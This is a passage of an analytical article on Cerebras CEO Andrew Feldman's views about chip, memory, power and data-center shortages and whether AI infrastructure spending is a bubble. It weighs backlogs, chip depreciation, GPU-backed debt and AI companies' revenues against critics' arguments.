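A finished building still needs chips. In the May interview, Feldman ranked factory space at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, as the tightest part of the supply chain and said "memory is number two", according to Podcast Digest's *Cerebras CEO Andrew Feldman on the Future of Data Centres* (2026). GPUs use a stacked type called high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, and only Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix make it. Feldman said memory prices had risen four- or fivefold in some cases. He expected the shortage to last at least several years if demand stayed high.

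Feldman explained that manufacturing capacity grows in steps. Once a manufacturer has filled its existing plant, it has to build another to expand, which costs about $40 billion and takes five years. A company that started one in May 2026 would be selling its output in 2031, so it has to judge before building whether current demand will last.

Shortages also force buyers to accept older chips. Feldman said an AI company that bought computing capacity from Elon Musk had received chips one and a half to two generations old. Huxiu and Podcast Digest identify the buyer as OpenAI, but 20VC's own page for the episode, *Cerebras CEO on the Future of Data Centres, Token Costs and Memory* (2026), names Anthropic.

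Cerebras avoids the HBM shortage because its memory is built into the wafer. Feldman called this a structural advantage, and it is one on price. But it also makes Cerebras more dependent on TSMC's factory space, the scarcest item on Feldman's list. Now that Cerebras shares inference work with AMD and Nvidia GPUs, a shortage of HBM for those GPUs can also delay Cerebras's customers.

Feldman thought that power might be the final limit, because AI turns electricity into intelligence. According to Huxiu's summary, he added that efficiency was also improving and that he couldn't yet tell whether those gains would be enough to avoid that limit. But Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, argued in March 2026 on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* that the bottleneck was moving from power and data centers to chipmaking. He expects that by 2030 it will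 be the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, and that they could cap AI compute at about 200 gigawatts a year.

That cap is well above the 114 gigawatts that the International Energy Agency projects all the world's data centers will draw on average in 2030. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the cap is based on chips and the projection on electricity used. Still, if the agency is right, the world would run short of powered buildings before ASML's machines became the limit, and Feldman's guess would be the better one. For Patel to be right, builders would have to find power much faster than the agency expects.

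By December 2026, Feldman was saying that the industry was "mostly constrained by data centers at this minute", although demand for inference was also more than any chipmaker could deliver. This is consistent with his ranking in May, which covered the parts that go into a computer. In the same interview, he had also said that the industry couldn't build data centers fast enough.

### Cerebras runs short of buildings

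Cerebras needed little data center space while it mainly sold machines, because the buyer supplied the building. *Risk Factors*, a chapter of its prospectus, says that, unlike hardware sales, the inference service launched in 2024 required data center capacity.

Cerebras's need for data center power has grown quickly. In 2025 it opened a 10-megawatt site in Oklahoma City. Its contract with OpenAI calls for 750 megawatts, equal to 75 such sites, delivered in stages. By August 2026, Cerebras had 600 megawatts under contract (Cerebras, 2026), and The Energy Mag's *Cerebras Systems Details Q2 2026 Results* reports that this capacity is due by the end of 2027. That is four-fifths of what OpenAI alone has ordered, and contracted space is still several steps away from being a working data center. Cerebras also said its manufacturing capacity would grow more than tenfold during 2026, so it could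 soon have far more machines than places to put them.

The shortage has already cost Cerebras money. The company expected its preferred measure of gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a product) to fall from 46.5 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to between 36 and 38 percent in the second, according to Quartz (2026). Its chief financial officer, Bob Komin, said a key reason was that Cerebras was leasing back data center capacity it had previously deployed with an existing client. He expected this to take 10 to 15 percentage points off its cloud margins for the rest of the year.

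According to MarketBeat (2026), Cerebras described the arrangement as temporary while it built out its own data centers, and it kept its long-term target of at least 60 percent. Dina (2026) reported in *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites* that the company's stock still fell 10 percent, even though revenue had nearly doubled.

Third-quarter results followed the same pattern. Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026) puts revenue on the company's preferred measure at $230.9 million, above the $214.7 million analysts expected, and gross margin at 20 percent, far below the expected 35.7 percent. The 20 percent may use a different accounting basis from the June figures, and rent may not explain the whole drop. Still, Cerebras had customers and was earning much less from each dollar they spent than investors had hoped.

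According to Lichtenberg, Cerebras's quarterly filing also showed that it had fallen behind on the capacity it owed OpenAI, and the company warned that it might still be running late for some of 2027. Feldman's explanation was that the data centers were late and the chips were not. The planned rise in chip production supports his explanation. The leaseback is weaker evidence, because leased capacity can include installed machines as well as space, and a company short of either might want it back.

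### Do delays smooth the boom?

Feldman also sees some good in the delays. In May, Stebbings raised the technology investor Gavin Baker's argument that there would be real trouble if supply could meet all of today's demand at once. Baker compared permit delays to the signals on freeway ramps that let cars on a few at a time and keep traffic moving. Feldman called the analogy extremely thoughtful and added his own, recalling that on his first visit to a Las Vegas buffet he ate everything in front of him and felt ill for days. Baker's firm, Atreides, is an investor in Cerebras, as 20VC noted in *Cerebras CEO, Andrew Feldman on Why Raise $1BN and Delay the IPO* (2025).

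This argument has some merit, because a company that has to wait two years for a building can see whether its customers are still there before it orders the next one. But engineers set ramp signals according to the traffic, whereas the delays caused by town councils and turbine makers' waiting lists don't depend on how much AI people will want in 2028.

Long waits also push companies to order earlier. Feldman praised OpenAI's Sam Altman for this, calling it a "superpower" to trust a forecast a year or two ahead and sign contracts for power, data centers and hardware. When many companies do this, commitments accumulate before the buildings exist. Fortune reported that the three largest cloud companies had signed $379 billion in leases that had not yet begun, in addition to $209 billion in existing lease obligations. If many of the late buildings open in the same year, the delays will have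 bunched new supply together instead of spreading it out.

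## Whether AI infrastructure spending is a bubble

Feldman has denied at least five times since October 2025 that AI infrastructure is a bubble, and his reasons have become more specific. The first denial is available only as a reporter's paraphrase. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI inference boom sparks wave of global data center expansion* (2025), he saw the growing demand for compute as a sustained trend and pointed to OpenAI, Anthropic and the makers of coding tools, which were all asking for more capacity.

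He was blunter at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, where he said, "This isn't a bubble." He described it as how a new technology spreads through an entire economy. Nair reported the remark in *Nvidia AI Dominance Challenged, Says Cerebras CEO at Davos* without naming the interviewer. It probably comes from his interview with the Indian news site Moneycontrol, because TelecomTalk's *Only a Fool Would Overlook India, Says Cerebras CEO on AI Partnerships* quotes a nearly identical phrase from that interview.

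On May 14, the day Cerebras shares began trading, he told Fortune that demand for AI chips was not speculative. Nolan and Goldman (2026), in *Cerebras CEO says AI chip demand is ‘not speculative’ as shares double*, quoted him contrasting the industry with the film *Field of Dreams*, whose hero builds a baseball field and trusts that people will come. Later that month he gave Stebbings the full argument, as Podcast Digest recorded it:

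1. In past bubbles, such as railroads in the 1880s and fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s, builders ran far ahead of demand.
2. The AI industry is building behind demand. Cerebras has a $25 billion backlog (work that customers have contracted for and it has not yet delivered), and Nvidia and AMD have backlogs too.
3. Building behind demand "is not a characteristic of a bubble", so this isn't one.

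In December 2026 he went further and argued that historical bubbles had lacked real demand, whereas "this is a demand-led rally", as Lichtenberg reported.

People usually call something a bubble when investment or prices rise far above what later income can justify. Feldman's narrower test covers buildings and chips but not share prices, and data centers can be full while their suppliers are overpriced. Investors valued Cerebras at $8.1 billion in the autumn of 2025 and at about $64 billion, or 125 times its 2025 revenue, in May 2026.

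When Investment Reports asked Feldman in November 2025 about soaring chip stocks, he said valuations were rising because the opportunity was "mind-bogglingly large". One comparison he made was to the rise of the networking equipment company Cisco in the late 1990s. Cisco's shares lost more than 80 percent of their value between 2000 and 2002, even though the internet kept growing.

### Railroads and fiber had customers

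Fiber supports Feldman's case less than he suggests, because its builders did have real demand. In *Internet traffic growth* (2003), the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimated that traffic had been roughly doubling every year. Many builders had relied on a popular claim that it doubled every 100 days, or grew nearly thirteenfold a year. Engineers also learned to send far more data down each strand. Demand grew quickly, but capacity grew much faster, and a lot of fiber lay unused for years. Feldman's hundredfold forecast requires AI demand to grow about 2.5-fold a year, which isn't much faster than internet traffic grew through the telecom bust.

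The investor and writer Paul Kedrosky makes a similar case about railroads in The Ringer's *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question* (2026). He thinks AI is an incredibly important technology and that railroads were also a very good idea. But companies eventually abandoned roughly half of the track laid in the peak years, and a series of financial crashes followed the construction. Each builder could accept losses because it hoped to be one of the few survivors, and Kedrosky hears the same reasoning from AI companies today. He calls the result a "rational bubble", in which the landlord, the lender and the chip buyer each make a sensible decision but together build more than customers will pay for.

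Kedrosky overstates how reliable this pattern is. He said a buildout without a crash would be the first in modern economic history, but cloud companies built data centers throughout the 2010s without one. He also said AI construction accounted for 50 to 80 percent of US economic growth, depending on the quarter and the source. The economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that data center construction had raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent so far, because most of the money is spent on imports. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless Kedrosky's includes the imports. Derek Thompson, his interviewer, had accepted the bubble argument in 2025 but had doubts by March 2026, partly because of AI agents.

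Feldman's allies answer the fiber comparison more directly than he does. One of them, Gavin Baker, whose firm owns part of Cerebras, took up the question with David George of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz in Baker and George (2026), *Is AI a Bubble?*. George's colleague Martin Casado said, "There's no dark GPUs," according to a transcript in StationLM's *Latent Space*. That is a real difference from 2001, but builders who can't finish data centers on time are unlikely to have many idle chips yet, and a glut would appear only once the late projects opened. In StationLM's *Why Cerebras CEO Andrew Feldman Built The World's Largest Computer Chip* (2026), a transcript of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, Feldman said the shortage of powered buildings would last at least another 15 or 18 months, which takes it only to the second half of 2027.

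### What a backlog measures

A large backlog does not necessarily mean that many customers are waiting for chips today. Cerebras reported a backlog of $24.6 billion when it filed to go public, but expected to record only about 15 percent of that as revenue within the first two years, according to Tech & Business' *Cerebras files for IPO with 20x revenue growth but heavy customer concentration*. The other $21 billion or so depends largely on deliveries after the period in which Feldman was sure there would be a shortage. By the second quarter of 2026 the backlog was $25.4 billion, and Cerebras planned to more than triple its revenue in 2027.

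Telecom companies also placed large orders during a shortage. In 2000, many ordered more equipment than they needed, sometimes from several suppliers at once, to be sure of getting some. The orders vanished when their money ran out, and Cisco wrote off about $2.25 billion of inventory in 2001.

Some of this could happen again, because several suppliers' backlogs depend on the same few buyers. TelecomTalk noted that OpenAI had signed deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom before it signed with Cerebras. In October 2025, Feldman reportedly described large infrastructure deals as "options on the future", because customers couldn't tell how much compute they would need in six or twelve months. The phrase comes from *Cerebras CEO on Why Raise $1BN and Delay the IPO* (2025), an automatic summary that gets the name of his company wrong, so it may not be exact. But the holder of an option can decline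 to use it, so deals of this kind are a weak basis for certainty about demand.

Contracts are firmer now than many orders were in 2000. Cerebras's figure counts obligations under signed contracts, and accounting rules exclude those that a customer can cancel without a substantial penalty. Evan Conrad, whose company SF Compute runs a market for GPU time, said in Village Global's *Evan Conrad on the AI Compute Bubble, GPU Offtake* that companies renting out GPUs have also become more careful. They now take deposits and lock customers in for several years. If a cluster sits idle, the customer's deposit runs down first, so Conrad expects the losses to fall on the shareholders of AI startups that raised huge sums, signed long contracts and never released a successful product.

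None of this helps if a very large customer runs out of money, and OpenAI accounts for about $20 billion of Cerebras's $25 billion backlog. The remaining $5 billion or so is still roughly ten times the company's 2025 revenue, so Cerebras does have other demand, but that amount is weak support for a claim about a whole industry. Revenue was already concentrated in 2025, when 86 percent came from two customers in the United Arab Emirates: G42, which also owns a minority stake in Cerebras, and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

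According to Nolan and Goldman, Feldman answered that investors understand that companies like Cerebras and Nvidia rely on a few very large customers because those customers are furthest ahead. But investors were nervous by December. Prior (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras* that the relationship with OpenAI was moving Cerebras's stock more than any technology partnership announced that month, including the one with Nvidia.

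OpenAI also holds warrants, which let it buy Cerebras shares at a set price. A warrant given to a customer works like a discount paid in stock, so the more valuable the shares become, the less OpenAI effectively pays for its compute. Cerebras leaves the cost of customer warrants out of its preferred financial measures. The contract is still evidence that OpenAI wants fast inference, but it would be stronger evidence if OpenAI were paying entirely in cash.

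### Nvidia's money and Musk's spare computers

Feldman criticizes similar arrangements at Nvidia. He told Stebbings in May that Nvidia had "funded and backstopped and over-allocated" to the neoclouds. He said Nvidia wanted to create competitors for the largest cloud companies, and that this had produced a dependence "which is probably not healthy". In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel also says Nvidia's Jensen Huang is funding neoclouds to bring about a "multipolar world".

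Suppose Nvidia invests $2 billion in a neocloud, which borrows another $8 billion and spends the full $10 billion on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia records $10 billion in sales, $2 billion of which was its own money. If Feldman is right about the neoclouds, Nvidia's backlog overstates independent demand, and he can't rely on it so heavily in his second premise. He was competing with Nvidia when he made his claim about the neoclouds, so he had a reason to make its customers look weak.

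CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, rejects the charge of a circular economy. He told Fortune (2025) that companies were working closely together because of a severe supply shortage. Casado argues that customers will use the chips regardless of who paid for them. Even if both are right, the investment can still fail, because a chip in constant use can bring in less rent than it cost to buy.

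The computers that Anthropic rented from Elon Musk's xAI and SpaceX complicate both sides of the bubble argument. Feldman said Musk "had them sitting around", which would mean that at least one company had built ahead of its own demand. The only evidence that they were idle is this remark by Feldman, whose company competes with the maker of the chips. But Anthropic rented them even though they were older models, and 20VC summarized Feldman's view as "They got a deal that was available."

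In the telecom bust, a company with spare fiber struggled to find anyone who needed it. Musk found a tenant for his spare machines, which supports Feldman's claim that the industry as a whole is short of compute. The lease doesn't show what would happen if several companies had spare machines at once.

### Whether the chips can repay their cost

Data center owners have to recover the cost of their chips before the chips lose their value, and people disagree about how long chips stay valuable. Jonathan Ross of Groq estimated about 18 months. Some accounts of Feldman's October 2025 interview make it easy to mistake that estimate for his own. Feldman argued that a chip's age matters less than how much faster and more power-efficient newer chips are.

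His test makes economic sense. Suppose electricity and space for an old chip cost $1 for every million tokens it produces. If a new chip can produce them for $1.20, including its purchase price, the owner should keep the old one. If the new chip's cost falls to 80 cents, the old one is worth replacing even though it still works. A shortage of chips keeps old ones in service longer, but a shortage of power leads owners to replace them sooner, because they take up electricity that better chips could use.

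Feldman's sales pitch raises a problem under this test. If wafers were 10 to 30 times better than GPUs for most work, many of the GPUs that neoclouds bought with borrowed money would quickly lose value. He avoids that conclusion by saying that GPUs make slow tokens very cheaply, which would keep the older ones in use.

David Rosenthal, an early Nvidia engineer, thinks owners are underestimating the loss. In his blog post *Depreciation* (2025), he compares AI chips to Bitcoin-mining machines, which had an economic life of about 16 months, though their owners spread the cost over five years. On that schedule, a miner who paid $6,000 for a machine would report a cost of $100 a month when the true cost was $375, and would look much more profitable than he was. Anthropic's lease of older GPUs suggests that AI chips stay useful for longer than 16 months, at least while compute is scarce.

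Lenders are exposed to the same risk. The investor Tomasz Tunguz estimates that companies have borrowed more than $10 billion against GPUs, at interest rates of around 14 percent, on the assumption that the chips will hold their value for four to six years. A neocloud that borrows $100 million on those terms and repays it in equal installments over five years owes about $29 million a year. Say its chips earn $40 million in the first year, after power and other running costs:

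| Yearly fall in earnings | Earned over five years | Owed over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $164 million | $146 million |
| 20% | $134 million | $146 million |

Every chip could be in use for all five years in both cases. Feldman's argument predicts that the data center will be full, but a lender cannot judge from that alone whether the loan is safe.

Feldman has been relaxed about this debt. He told Odd Lots that CoreWeave's GPU-backed borrowing was "extremely creative", and that he had no opinion on whether a market in compute derivatives, which let people bet on or insure against changes in the price of compute, was a good idea. 20VC titled one part of the October 2025 interview "Evaluating the Data Centre Economy: Many Will Lose Money". The wording is the show's, and its headings have overstated his views before, but it would be an important concession if Feldman agreed with it.

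### Whether AI users earn enough to pay for it

In late 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double the figure a year earlier, and a profit of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). This supports Feldman's claim that customers want the hardware, but those customers still have to earn back what they spent on it.

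Ordinary businesses show less sign of that. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown. Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that companies could profitably automate about 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks within ten years and would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4 percent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over the decade. In a US economy of roughly $31 trillion, that is about $200 billion a year, while Nvidia's worldwide sales alone now run at more than $460 billion a year. If Acemoglu is right, current spending is far too high no matter how long the waiting lists are.

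But his estimate looks dated, because he based the share of tasks worth automating on a study of computer vision and made the estimate before agents could do a day's programming. The flat survey results may also reflect a delay in AI's effects. Feldman and Stebbings discussed the economic historian Paul David's work on how electricity raised productivity only after factories had reorganized around it. That is a good reason to expect larger gains from AI later, but owners of today's chips may miss them, because a chip bought in 2026 may be obsolete before its users have finished reorganizing.

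Anthropic's accounts contain evidence for both sides. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Growth that fast is hard to dismiss as speculation. The company also had an operating loss of $567 million, about 3 percent of revenue, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term compute contracts. Those contracts fit Feldman's account of an industry short of capacity.

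But Anthropic also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly over ten years, they would cost about $90 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue was $68 billion on an annualized basis. Revenue grew 47 percent in that quarter, down from 144 percent in the previous quarter. Another quarter of 47 percent growth would bring annualized revenue to $100 billion, which would cover the commitments but leave little for anything else.
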